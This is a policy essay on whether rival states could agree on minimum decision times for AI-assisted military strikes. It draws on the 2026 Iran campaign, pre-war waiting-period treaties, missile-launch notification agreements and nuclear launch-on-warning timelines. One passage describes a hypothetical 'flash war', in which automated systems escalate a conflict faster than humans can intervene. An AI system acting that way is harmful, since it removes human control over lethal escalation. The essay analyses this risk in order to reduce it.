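# Could rival states agree on minimum decision times for AI-assisted military action?

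## What a minimum decision time is, and how AI shortens military decisions

A minimum decision time is the shortest time that rival states agree must pass between a specified trigger, such as an alert or a recommendation from an AI system, and a specified military act. Most arms control limits the number, type or range of weapons, while a minimum decision time would limit how quickly a state may act. The idea has become more relevant because armed forces now use AI to find targets, compare options and recommend strikes, and work that took staffs hours or days can take seconds. It is an open question whether rivals could agree to slow some of these decisions so that human judgment keeps a place in them.

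In a hypothetical example, States A and B each use a decision-support system, meaning software that gathers, ranks or recommends options while a human formally decides. They agree that when the software recommends a strike on the other's territory, neither state will launch that strike for one hour unless the other's weapons are already in flight. This rule has a trigger (the recommendation), a waiting period (one hour), a forbidden act (the launch) and an exception (an attack already under way).

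Each part can cause problems. If A's software only lists a site as "of interest" and an officer turns that into a recommendation fifty minutes later, A and B could disagree about when the hour started. If the agreement forbids launching but allows fuelling and aiming, A can prepare during the hour and fire as soon as it ends, though the delay may still be worth having because someone could call off the strike in the meantime. The exception is probably the most delicate part, because somebody has to judge that B's weapons are in flight. If that judgment relies on an automated warning system, a false alarm would lift the restriction when it is most needed.

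A minimum decision time limits conduct, whereas the best-known arms treaties limit capability. The 1987 INF Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the 2010 New START treaty capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. A promise to wait an hour is easier to break in a crisis than a ban on missiles, because the state still has all its weapons and can fire them at once. But the promise doesn't require states to give up any capability. That is a considerable advantage with AI, because armies use much the same software for logistics and training as for targeting, and copies of software are far harder to count than missiles.

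### Four stages and three levels

A military decision has four stages. In detection, a sensor or an analyst picks something up. In assessment, people or software work out what it is and what they could do about it. Authorisation is when someone with the authority to approve an act does so. Execution runs from the order to the impact.

Drafters of a time rule have to specify which of these stages the interval covers, because an hour has a different effect in each case. If the hour runs from detection to launch, a slow data link could use up fifty-five minutes and leave the commander five. An hour between recommendation and authorisation gives a person time to think, but doesn't ensure that they use it. An hour between authorisation and launch lets a superior reverse the decision, but adds no time for making it.

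A minimum decision time also has an upper limit, set by the decision window: the time a human has between receiving usable information and the last moment when acting would still work. If the minimum is longer than the window, the agreement requires a state to wait until it is too late to act, and no government is likely to comply.

The time available for a military decision varies greatly with its level. Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI’s Military Applications*, separates the effects of AI at the tactical, theatre and strategic levels, and decision times can be divided the same way. Tactical decisions concern single engagements, such as a ship's crew facing an incoming missile, and are made in seconds. Theatre-level decisions, about operations and target lists, take anything from minutes to days. Strategic decisions, about war or nuclear use, have the widest range. A government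 can debate an invasion for weeks, but a nuclear missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact, which Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, treat as the fixed limit on nuclear decision-making. Qi, who teaches at Peking University, expects the danger to grow with the level, because tactical uses are fairly contained, while fast decisions across a whole theatre could escalate an isolated incident into a confrontation that commanders struggle to stop.

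### How AI speeds up each stage

The best-documented system in use is the Maven Smart System, a US military platform built around software from the data company Palantir. US Central Command relied on it in Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

Detection used to be limited by how much imagery people could review. American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan filmed more than analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a satellite-company executive's 2022 estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the firm's imagery. Maven's computer-vision models label possible targets in live video and satellite pictures, and analysts then confirm or reject the labels. AI also speeds up the delivery of intelligence. Lt. Gen. Michael Conley,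 who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, told senators in May 2026 that getting top-secret threat intelligence to an aircrew by hand would take 20 to 30 minutes. Seck's *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (2026) reports that, with AI tools, the same intelligence reached cockpits over Iran in two or three seconds.

Assessment used to consist largely of collecting data. In an interview quoted by CSIS, Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, recalled that his people spent 97 percent of their time on collection and 3 percent on analysis. Maven puts the data sources on one map. Since late 2024 it has also included Claude, a large language model from Anthropic, which commanders can use to draw up target lists by category and rank the targets by importance (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

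Two US Air Force experiments timed this stage. In the first, in July 2025, software had to pick the best available weapon for a target that operators had already identified. It took under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams, with about the same accuracy, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). In the next experiment in the series, the task was to plan whole courses of action, with routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. Human planners needed about 19 minutes and the software under one. Evaluators judged 97 percent of the best software's plans viable, compared with 48 percent of the human ones, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

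That last comparison somewhat favours the software, since it sets the best software against typical human performance, in a simulation where the organisers had to insert bad weather by hand. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted the result with other recent Air Force tests, in which experimental planning algorithms made subtle errors. The gain in speed still looks solid, but the gain in quality needs more evidence than one experiment that the Air Force ran and publicised itself.

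AI formally has no role in the authorisation stage. Maven keeps a human in the loop, meaning that the system cannot act until a person approves. It is not an autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, insisted on 11 March 2026 that humans would always decide what to shoot and when, in a statement carried by DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026).

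But software can shorten this stage indirectly, by producing more for people to approve. Amoroso and colleagues draw on press investigations of Israeli targeting in Gaza, in which an unnamed source said output grew "from 50 targets a year to 100 targets a day". Reviewers felt pressure to keep up, and one said they spent about 20 seconds on each target. The three scholars call this an induced scarcity of time, because the hurry came from the hierarchy rather than the situation. The accounts come from anonymous insiders, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but it is easy to believe that people with a quota to meet would rush their reviews.

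Much of the time saved in execution comes from removing handovers. Operators used to move each detection manually through eight or nine separate systems before anyone could strike. In Maven, they can choose the target, compare the aircraft or missiles within reach and send the order from the same screen. The weapon's flight takes as long as before, but according to Klare, once it lands the software can process the damage reports and draw up a new target list within minutes, so the cycle starts again sooner.

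### What the Iran figures measure

In his *Written Statement for the Record* to Congress in May 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven and a companion data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and that the time needed to synchronise targeting across Central Command's region had fallen from weeks to hours (Stanley, 2026). He did not define where either interval begins or ends. No aircraft reaches a target in seconds, so the first claim must refer to a step of staff work rather than the whole targeting process. Negotiators would immediately face the same ambiguity in defining a minimum decision time.

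The strike counts are firmer. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. They had passed 5,500 by 11 March and reached 13,000 in 38 days, which is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. Stanley repeated the 13,000 figure at a conference covered by Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

It is harder to establish how much of this tempo comes from AI. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that Cooper described the opening as nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 assault on Iraq. The two comparisons almost certainly use different measures. Strike counts also depend on how many aircraft and munitions are available and how much planners prepared before the war. A month into the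 campaign, Bateman and Manson (2026) stressed that key details of how the military was using AI remained hidden from the public. Almost every published figure comes from officials who want more of the technology.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff. This may be the most informative comparison because it holds output constant.

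The simplest kind of time rule can delay strikes without increasing the attention each target gets. If a cell of 20 people had handled the first day's 1,000 targets in Iran, working 24 hours without sleep, they would have had 480 working hours between them, or just under half an hour of one person's attention per target across all stages. With a minimum decision time of one hour, all 1,000 targets could wait at the same time, so the strikes would begin an hour later and then proceed at the same rate, with no more attention for any target. To protect the time spent on each target, the parties would also have to regulate something else, such as the number of strikes one officer may approve in an hour.

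A minimum decision time does not guarantee that anyone will use it to check the target, either. On the first day of the war, a US strike hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab. It killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The school stood on land that had once been part of a military base. A preliminary Central Command assessment, summarised by Klare, found that intelligence maps had never been updated to show the change, and that the site had gone onto an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the *New York Times* that human error was the likelier cause than new technology, and the Pentagon has not published its findings. Extra time would have saved the school only if someone had used it to check whether the map was correct.

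Comparable timings for other countries are scarce. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, the report of a Harvard study group, describes how Ukraine combined commercial satellite images with classified intelligence to direct long-range strikes around Kherson, and how researchers in Xi'an used a Chinese language model to generate military simulations. It gives no timings for either. China evidently wants the same acceleration, since Qi lists a faster link between battlefield awareness and firepower among the advantages that both countries seek.

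### Whether faster analysis gives people more time

So far speed has looked like the enemy of deliberation. Many officers see it the other way round, and they have a good case. Let *R* be the moment at which usable information reaches the person deciding, and *L* the last moment at which acting still works. The decision window is then

*W* = *L* − *R*.

Faster detection and assessment make *R* earlier. If *L* does not change, each minute the software saves leaves one more minute for thinking.

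Conley's cockpits are the clearest example. A crew that learns of a missile battery 20 minutes sooner can turn away from it, and nobody has to shoot any earlier. Conley credited the tool with saving "a lot of aircraft". Cukor's percentages also support this. An analyst who spends 97 percent of an hour collecting data has less than two minutes left to analyse it. If software halves the collection time, the analyst has about 31 minutes. A Canadian officer who took part in the second Air Force experiment, quoted by Henley, hoped that machines would free up time for the human side of war. CSIS likewise holds that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without loss of rigour or judgment.

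Amoroso and colleagues think the hope that AI will give leaders more time is an illusion in nuclear early warning, where the missile's flight fixes *L*. Even a very accurate system will sometimes report missiles that do not exist, and a single false report could start a nuclear war, so officers have to check every alarm. Checking is slow because the reasoning of such systems is opaque and they can make mistakes that no human observer would make. If the extra checking takes a time *V*, the window shrinks to *L* − *R* − *V*. To use made-up numbers, if AI delivers the warning six minutes earlier but its output needs seven more minutes of checking, the leaders lose a minute.

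This objection is fair but weaker than it first appears. No measurements support it, and officers also had to check warnings from older systems, so only the additional checking counts against AI. Software that confirmed an alarm using a second, independent sensor might even reduce *V*. The public evidence does not show whether the net effect is positive or negative.

The more serious difficulty is that *L* changes, except in cases like missile flight, because it depends partly on the opponent, who is also buying software. If B can move its launchers within ten minutes of being seen, A has only those ten minutes to hit them, however early A's analysts had their information.

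The extreme case is flash war, in which automated systems react to one another and escalate a conflict faster than people can intervene, much as trading programs have set off sudden stock market crashes. For example, one side's software might estimate a 70 percent chance of attack and trigger a defensive posture, which the other side's software classifies as preparation for an attack. Each side's response then confirms the other's forecast.

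The 70 percent example comes from *The Politics of Speed*, an April 2026 United Nations University essay that argues governments should regulate how fast military AI responds as well as what it does. The essay cites no actual flash war, and the loop occurs only if both sides respond automatically. Maven does not formally meet that condition because an officer approves each strike, but it would come close in practice if the officer approved everything within seconds.

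Commanders can also choose to give up the time AI saves by acting well before *L*. Most of the evidence from 2026 suggests that they do. Cooper praised AI for letting leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react", which is a reason to act early. Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, urged the armed forces in January to "accelerate like hell". The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* takes the phrase as a summary of his outlook, although he was talking about adopting AI, not about firing sooner. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review a target is "exceedingly small", and that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

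None of these people claims that the software required the haste. In Iran, the United States chose when to begin and largely chose when to strike fixed sites such as factories and headquarters, so commanders could have given reviewers more time. But a commander who does this alone has to assume that the opponent won't use the same minutes to move or to fire first. A minimum decision time that bound both sides would preserve some of the time the software saves. The earlier the information arrives, the longer that minimum can be within a given window.

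## Treaties that imposed waiting periods and advance notice

Governments have been writing minimum times into agreements for more than a century. Between 1907 and 1919, diplomats tried three times to make states pause before going to war, but most of those efforts had failed by the end of the 1930s. During the Cold War, rivals made more modest agreements to notify each other before missile launches and large military exercises, and some of those rules still work.

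### Delays before war

In February 1904 Japanese torpedo boats attacked the Russian fleet at Port Arthur before Japan had declared war. Russia accused Japan of treachery, but states had rarely declared war before attacking. A British general who studied the wars of 1700 to 1872 found fewer than ten cases in which a declaration came before the fighting, and counted thirty unannounced attacks by Britain and thirty-six by France. Higgins reports these figures in his 1909 commentary in *The Hague Peace Conferences and Other International Conferences*, which covers the 1907 conference that took up the problem of undeclared attacks.

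That conference produced Hague Convention III. Its first article, in the text published by the US State Department, bars hostilities "without previous and explicit warning", either a declaration of war with reasons or an ultimatum. The article sets no interval between the warning and the start of hostilities, and the delegates knew they were omitting one. A year earlier, a society of international lawyers had drafted three rules on the subject, and the third called for a delay long enough that nobody could treat the warning as a formality. France based its proposal on the other two.

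The Dutch delegate, General den Beer Poortugael, tried to restore the delay with an amendment barring hostilities until 24 hours after the other government received the declaration. He argued that without a fixed period, a state could cut the warning to half an hour or less. Colonel Michelson of Russia supported him, arguing that guaranteed notice would let states stop keeping their forces ready for instant mobilisation and give neutral governments a day to attempt a reconciliation. The delegates rejected the amendment by 16 votes to 13, with 5 abstentions. Six of the eight great powers voted against it, Russia voted in favour and Austria-Hungary abstained.

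France, Germany and Japan opposed the delay without explaining why. Higgins suggests this was probably because fleets, unlike armies, were often hard to locate, and a day's movement by warships might matter a great deal at the start of a war. British officials were more candid in 1910, calling the fixed interval an undue restriction on the rights of belligerents and working out how to profit from its absence. Britain could hand its declaration to the enemy's embassy in London at 8 a.m., allow an hour for the news to reach the enemy capital, and seize every enemy merchant ship in British ports at 9.

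The two recent enemies voted closely in line with their interests, as Japan had just gained from a surprise attack on Russia. A mandatory delay most disadvantages the states that benefit most from moving first. Negotiators would probably meet the same split over AI, with the fastest armed forces least interested in a minimum decision time.

The convention did change behaviour for a while. *The Harvard Crimson* observed in *German Acts Basis of War* (1917) that declarations before hostilities had been the rule in the First World War. The warnings were short, though. Germany gave Belgium twelve hours to answer its ultimatum of 2 August 1914. In 1941 Poortugael's fear came true almost exactly. Japan planned to deliver a note in Washington about half an hour before its aircraft reached Pearl Harbor, but its embassy took too long to prepare it, and the US secretary of state received it roughly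 an hour after the attack started. The note only broke off negotiations and did not declare war.

William Jennings Bryan, who became US secretary of state in 1913, wanted a much longer pause. His "cooling-off" treaties, which the United States signed with one country at a time, applied to every kind of dispute, including those about national honour. The UK Treaty Series' *Treaty between the United Kingdom and the United States of America* (1914) required the two governments to refer any dispute that diplomacy failed to settle to a permanent commission of five people. Neither could declare war or begin hostilities until the commission had reported. The commission had one year to do so, which the governments could shorten or extend by agreement. After the report, each government was free to act as it chose. Bryan thought the treaties could cover all disputes only if they left governments this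 freedom.

This is the closest historical precedent for the design of a minimum decision time. It has a trigger, an interval and a forbidden act, with no exception for urgency. The year began when the commission declared its investigation open, so neither government could quietly shift the start, as State A could in the earlier example by calling a recommendation something else. However, the treaty did not restrict military preparations, so a state could have spent the whole year arming.

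Bryan also expected that an angry government would find it hard to propose an inquiry. The commission could therefore offer its services without a request, but only if its members were unanimous. Each country had one of its own citizens on the commission, so either citizen could block the offer.

By late July 1914, about twenty of these treaties were before the US Senate. *Progress of the Peace Treaties*, an interview Bryan gave to the press, lists mainly Latin American and smaller European states, with Italy the only great power. Britain and France signed in September. By November, a British member of parliament, in a question recorded in Hansard (1914), put the number of other countries with such treaties at twenty-eight. Germany accepted the principle but did not sign a treaty, and neither did Austria-Hungary or Japan. The United States therefore had waiting periods with countries such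 as Norway and Portugal but not with Germany or Austria-Hungary, which it went to war with in 1917.

The principle faced its one hard test after a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* in May 1915. Bryan urged President Wilson to offer Germany a similar investigation, but Wilson refused, and Bryan resigned in June. The commissions were rarely used. The best-known use came in 1992, when Chile and the United States, with no war in prospect, relied on their 1914 treaty to settle compensation for the 1976 murder in Washington of Orlando Letelier, a former Chilean minister.

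The League of Nations, founded in 1920, extended the waiting period to all its members. Article 12 of *The Covenant of the League of Nations* (United Nations) required members to submit any dispute "likely to lead to a rupture" to arbitrators, a court or the League's Council, and barred them from going to war until three months after the outcome. The Council had six months to report, so submitting a dispute to it could delay war for about nine months. But under Article 15, if the Council members not party to the dispute could not agree on a report, League members kept the right to take whatever action they thought necessary, including war once the three months had passed.

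The Covenant also had a penalty, which the Hague Convention and Bryan's treaty with Britain lacked. Article 16 treated a member that went to war in breach of these rules as having committed an act of war against all the others, and required them to cut off trade and finance with it immediately.

The United States never joined the League of Nations. Its 1921 peace treaty with Germany expressly kept it outside the Covenant, according to the notes to the US State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations*. Germany was a member only from 1926 to 1935, and the Soviet Union only from 1934 to 1939.

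Japan's campaign in Manchuria began on 18 September 1931. The League's Assembly adopted its finding against Japan more than seventeen months later, on 24 February 1933, and Japan announced its withdrawal from the League the following month. Japan called the fighting an "incident" throughout and avoided the word "war". In 1907 the Chinese delegate had asked how war differed from a "military expedition", and Higgins found no sign that anyone had answered. A waiting period before "war" does little if the attacker can call its action something else. An agreement on AI would have the same weakness if it delayed "strikes" but left "defensive measures" undefined.

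The Italian case is more troubling, because the League acted quickly. Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935, and by 7 October the members of the Council had found it in violation of Article 12. The League imposed sanctions, but they left out oil, and Britain and France did not want to drive Italy towards Germany. Italy occupied Ethiopia, and the League lifted the sanctions on 15 July 1936. The other members had easily detected the breach but were unwilling to do what was needed to reverse it.

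Waiting periods before war then became rare in diplomacy. The UN Charter of 1945 prohibits the use of force unless a state is defending itself or the Security Council has authorised it, which leaves little room to negotiate how long an attacker must wait.

### Notice before launches and exercises

On 31 May 1988, during a summit in Moscow, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles. Each side must give at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. Notices go through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in Washington and Moscow that operate around the clock. A notification is valid for four days, so a short weather delay does not require a new one.

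The required notice is 24 hours, the same interval that most of the great powers refused in 1907. The wording covers any launch of such a missile, but in practice the rule applies to tests, since nobody seriously expects a government to announce a nuclear attack a day ahead. Engineers plan tests months in advance, so a day's notice is easy to give. It also benefits the launching state, because the other side's early-warning officers will be expecting the missile and are less likely to mistake it for an attack.

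The 1988 missile notification agreement has lasted well. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023. The next month a deputy foreign minister suggested that all missile notifications had stopped, but the foreign ministry then clarified that those under the 1988 agreement would continue. That agreement does not depend on New START, which expired in February 2026. India and Pakistan, whose relations are also poor, agreed in 2005 to give each other at least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests. The 1972 US-Soviet naval agreement also provides for advance notice of dangerous activities at sea.

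An attack in November 2024 showed how much the length of notice depends on the launch being a test. Russia fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The 1988 agreement did not cover the missile because its range is intermediate, but Russia still warned the United States through the same channel, about 30 minutes before the launch rather than a day. The warning was long enough to keep American officers from misreading the missile but too short to help Ukraine much.

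Exercises are harder to regulate than missile tests because an army on exercise can go straight into an invasion. The main rules are in the Vienna Document, a set of confidence-building measures, which are agreed practices that reduce the risk of states misreading each other's actions without cutting forces. The 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe are politically but not legally committed to it. The first version dates from 1990 and the current one from 2011. A state must give at least 42 days' notice of a land exercise involving 9,000 troops or 250 battle tanks, among other thresholds, and must normally invite foreign observers once 13,000 troops are involved. The notice rule also makes unannounced activity easier to recognise as a warning, because neighbours who see 20,000 soldiers gather near a border without notice of an exercise know that something is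 wrong.

The document makes an exception for activities that a state carries out without advance notice to the troops involved. The state only has to notify the others when the troops begin, and it need not invite observers unless the activity lasts more than 72 hours. This exception is sensible because commanders want to know how fast their units can react, and they can't learn much from an alert that the troops have known about for six weeks.

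The exception depends on what the soldiers know, so a general staff can plan an exercise for months, tell the units on the morning it starts, and still qualify. Other governments have no practical way to find out what a battalion had heard beforehand.

Russia revived large snap exercises in 2013. On 26 February 2014, President Putin ordered a readiness test of about 150,000 troops in western and central Russia while Russian soldiers without insignia were seizing Crimea. The exercise put a large force near Ukraine's borders just as Ukraine's new government had to decide whether to resist. NATO governments have since accused Russia of using snap exercises to avoid giving notice and to hide preparations for attack. They proposed lower thresholds and tighter rules for these exercises, but Russia declined to negotiate a new version of the Vienna Document.

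The numerical thresholds have caused problems too. For the Zapad 2017 exercise, Russia and Belarus declared about 12,700 troops, just under the level that would have required them to invite observers. Western estimates were several times higher.

In February 2022, with Russian forces massed around Ukraine, the Ukrainian government invoked a Vienna Document procedure that gives a state 48 hours to explain unusual military activity. Ukraine said it received no answer. Russia described its deployment in Belarus as an exercise, but troops from there took part in the invasion on 24 February. The Vienna Document remains formally in effect, and most other states still exchange data under it. But Russia has not supplied the required annual data on its armed forces since 2023, so the document now provides little information about the army that most worries its neighbours. Some of the document's practices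 survive. Belarus invited foreign observers to the Zapad exercise in September 2025, and American officers attended.

### Why notice has lasted better than delay

In these cases, states have followed rules requiring notice of planned, peaceful acts much more reliably than rules delaying acts they consider urgent, but several of the cases fit that distinction badly.

The Vienna Document requires advance notice, but Russia got around it when notice mattered most. The exercises of 2014 and 2022 were not peaceful, so they belong with the urgent acts. But the neighbours could not be sure which kind of exercise they were watching until it was over, which makes the distinction between peaceful and urgent acts less useful for prediction. Compliance seems to depend on whether the state needs surprise, which is unnecessary for a missile test but usually necessary for an invasion.

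In 1925 Greece halted an operation that it probably did consider urgent. Its troops had crossed into Bulgaria that October after a shooting at the border. The League's Council gave both sides 60 hours to withdraw behind their own frontiers, and Greece complied. The Council acted under Article 11, its general power to deal with threats of war, and not under the waiting period in Article 12. More importantly, Greece was a small state and the great powers on the Council agreed with one another. An agreement between the United States and China could not rely on a united group of stronger powers to make either side comply.

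The comparison is also a little unfair to the older treaties, which were tested by governments that had decided on conquest. The parties to the 1988 agreement have never gone to war with each other, and if they had, the agreement might look no better than the Covenant.

A minimum decision time for AI-assisted strikes would impose a delay, as the failed measures did, but not every strike is urgent. Commanders who plan to hit a factory next week lose very little by waiting an hour after the software recommends the strike. In that respect, their decision is more like a missile test than the attack on Port Arthur.

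The wait would also demand less of an attacker than Poortugael's 24 hours. His proposal required the attacker to announce the war and then hold back while the enemy prepared, and the naval objection was about what the enemy's ships could do in that time. A state that observes a minimum decision time does not have to tell its opponent that it is considering a strike, so it gives up some speed but keeps its surprise, unless the target moves in the meantime. However, this secrecy also prevents the opponent from seeing whether the state waited. Everyone could see that Italy had not waited for the Council in 1935, but nobody outside a command post would know whether an officer had approved a strike after an hour or after twenty seconds.

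## Nuclear launch on warning and attempts to give leaders more time

Waiting an hour to strike a factory does little harm, but a nuclear missile flies between Russia and the United States in half that time. Both countries keep the option of launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles when sensors indicate an incoming attack, before it lands. Missiles in fixed silos are easy to find, and launch on warning lets a government fire them before enemy warheads can destroy them. But it also means that one leader may have only minutes to decide on nuclear war, relying on warning systems that have raised false alarms.

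### Where the thirty minutes go

Land-based missiles from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines close to the US coast might take half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021). Podvig's *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (2006) put the flight time of Russian submarine missiles at about 25 minutes, because Russia kept no submarines near the US coast. American submarine missiles, it estimated, could hit Russia in 15 minutes or less.

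Bruce Blair, a former US missile launch officer, divided the half-hour the United States would have to launch on warning into steps. The timeline below follows his *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019).

| Minutes after Russian launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the rocket motors |
| 4 | Warning crews report how confident they are that the threat is real |
| 4–9 | Staff reach the president and whichever advisers they can find |
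| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates, while ground radars pick up the missiles (minutes 10–15) |
| 17–20 | The president gives the order and proves their identity, and the Pentagon sends it out |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order, then aim and unlock their missiles |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
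| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

The president has about seven minutes to decide (*W* = *L* − *R*). Usable information arrives at minute 10 (*R*), and the last useful moment to give the order is minute 17 (*L*), because completing the salvo takes another ten minutes after the order.

Other estimates of the decision time vary. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) gives less than 10 minutes for absorbing the information, reviewing the options and deciding. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, cites an upper limit of 12 minutes, and Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* gives two or three minutes at best. The exact procedures are secret, but the differences probably come from how long each estimate allows for assessment and transmission, since all start from roughly the same flight time.

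Careful thought would also be difficult in these minutes, and nobody can recall the missiles once they are launched. Blair notes that advisers sometimes fail to join the call in time, in both exercises and real events, and that those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views.

Suppose the United States and Russia agreed on a ten-minute minimum before any order to launch. In a 30-minute attack, the rule's effect would depend almost entirely on when the ten minutes began. If they began when satellites first detected the launch, they would end at minute 11, when the president had barely started deliberating, so the rule would barely delay a launch or add time to deliberate. If they began at the end of the briefing, the president could not give the order before minute 20. On Blair's figures, the first American missiles would then leave at minute 25 and the last at minute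 30. Russian warheads could start landing at minute 27, with perhaps three-fifths of the American missiles still in their silos.

In a 12-minute attack from a nearby submarine, launch on warning is barely possible even without a minimum decision time. At Blair's pace, the briefing ends at minute 10 and launching the first missile takes at least another five minutes, so it would leave at least three minutes after the first explosion. To launch before that explosion, the president would have to give the order by minute 7, probably before staff had finished setting up the call. A ten-minute minimum starting at detection would rule out launch on warning in this case.

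The worse loss in a submarine attack might be the chain of command. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) warned in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that submarine missiles could destroy many of the command posts and ground sensors. A president who waited ten minutes might survive but have no way to give an order.

Newer weapons may leave leaders even less time. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts the decision time against hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre around radars, at under ten minutes. That seems too pessimistic for a country with warning satellites, which can detect the heat of a glider's booster rocket as easily as any other. The glider mainly delays radar confirmation, which matters a good deal given how past alarms ended.

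### Five false alarms

Missile warning systems routinely produce doubtful signals. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine conferences in 1979 at which American officers discussed sensor readings, and another 78 about possible threats to North America. Officers moved up to the next level, a threat assessment conference with more senior commanders, only four times between January 1979 and June 1980. They had never convened the highest level, which brings in the president.

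On 9 November 1979, screens at the US-Canadian warning command, NORAD, and at two American command centres showed a mass Soviet attack. Test software simulating such an attack had somehow fed its data into the live display. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. According to Robert Gates, later US defence secretary, an aide woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 3 a.m. and reported 250 missiles, then 2,200. Brzezinski believed President Carter would have three to seven minutes to decide. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, the aide rang again to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reproduces this account, but Gates was retelling what Brzezinski had told him, so the exact timings are somewhat uncertain.

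A less famous false alarm five weeks earlier left even less time. A radar on the US west coast misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes the same aide, William Odom, wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

On 3 June 1980 the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. Real missiles might have landed within about 15 minutes. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, while the Pentagon's screen showed something different. Within minutes the command posts concluded that the data were false, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern and the screens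 did not match. A faulty 46-cent chip had been replacing zeros with twos in the messages NORAD sent to test its lines. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, later put the cost of fixing the chip, the test procedures and a facility at more than $16 million.

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 came from satellites that had entered service less than a year before. Their software reported one American missile, then several a few minutes later. Missiles from American silos would have taken about half an hour to arrive. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, checked the visual picture, which did not confirm the launches, and reported the alarm as false. He also doubted the new system and reasoned that the Americans would not start a war with a handful of missiles. Investigators reportedly traced the error to software that misread difficult lighting.

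Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, doubts the popular account that Petrov saved the world by not passing on the 1983 alarm. The alarm appears to have reached the General Staff automatically, and in peacetime Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The leaders first had to send a preliminary command, which opened the channels for such an order, and the procedure was then to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Podvig judges that the worst likely outcome was a preliminary command.

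On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar detected a large research rocket launched from northern Norway. A missile launched from an American submarine off that coast could have reached Moscow in about 15 minutes. Russian officers identified the rocket as harmless, though it is unclear how long they took. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, but Podvig thinks he probably had not. Norway had given notice of the launch, but the notice seems never to have reached the radar crew.

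Officers ended these alarms by comparing the warning with a second source, or with what they knew about how a war would probably start, and none ended because a leader thought hard about it. Extra time is therefore most useful if new evidence arrives during it. On Blair's timeline, American radars confirm an attack between minutes 10 and 15. A rule barring any launch order until a second type of sensor had confirmed the attack would therefore use up at most five of the president's seven minutes. It would also prevent a launch based on a satellite error like the Soviet one.

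Experts disagree about how dangerous the American alarms were. Hart and Goldwater denied that the country had come close to nuclear war, whereas GAO told Congress that US forces came "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be true, because starting a bomber's engines is premature but far short of launching a missile. None of the five alarms came during an acute confrontation, although US-Soviet relations were very tense in the autumn of 1983. The argument that nobody would attack without a preceding crisis would have reassured officers much less during something like the Cuban missile crisis.

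### De-alerting and the 1994 pledge

De-alerting means changing nuclear forces or procedures so that a launch takes longer. Some proposals would change only the plans. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) urged the United States to drop rapid-launch options without waiting for Russia. An April 2015 article from the Carnegie Endowment proposed that the two countries give up launch on warning together, stop practising it in exercises and work out detailed verification later. A 2019 Carnegie proposal would let the president "decide under attack" by ordering a response that forces would carry out after a delay.

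Other proposals change the hardware. Crews could disable a part of each missile so that someone would have to visit the silo before a launch, which takes hours. Removing the warheads and storing them elsewhere would add days or weeks. A change of plan adds the least protection, because a president can reverse it during the same phone call. Storing warheads separately protects best against a mistaken launch, but it is the most cumbersome option and the one armed forces most dislike.

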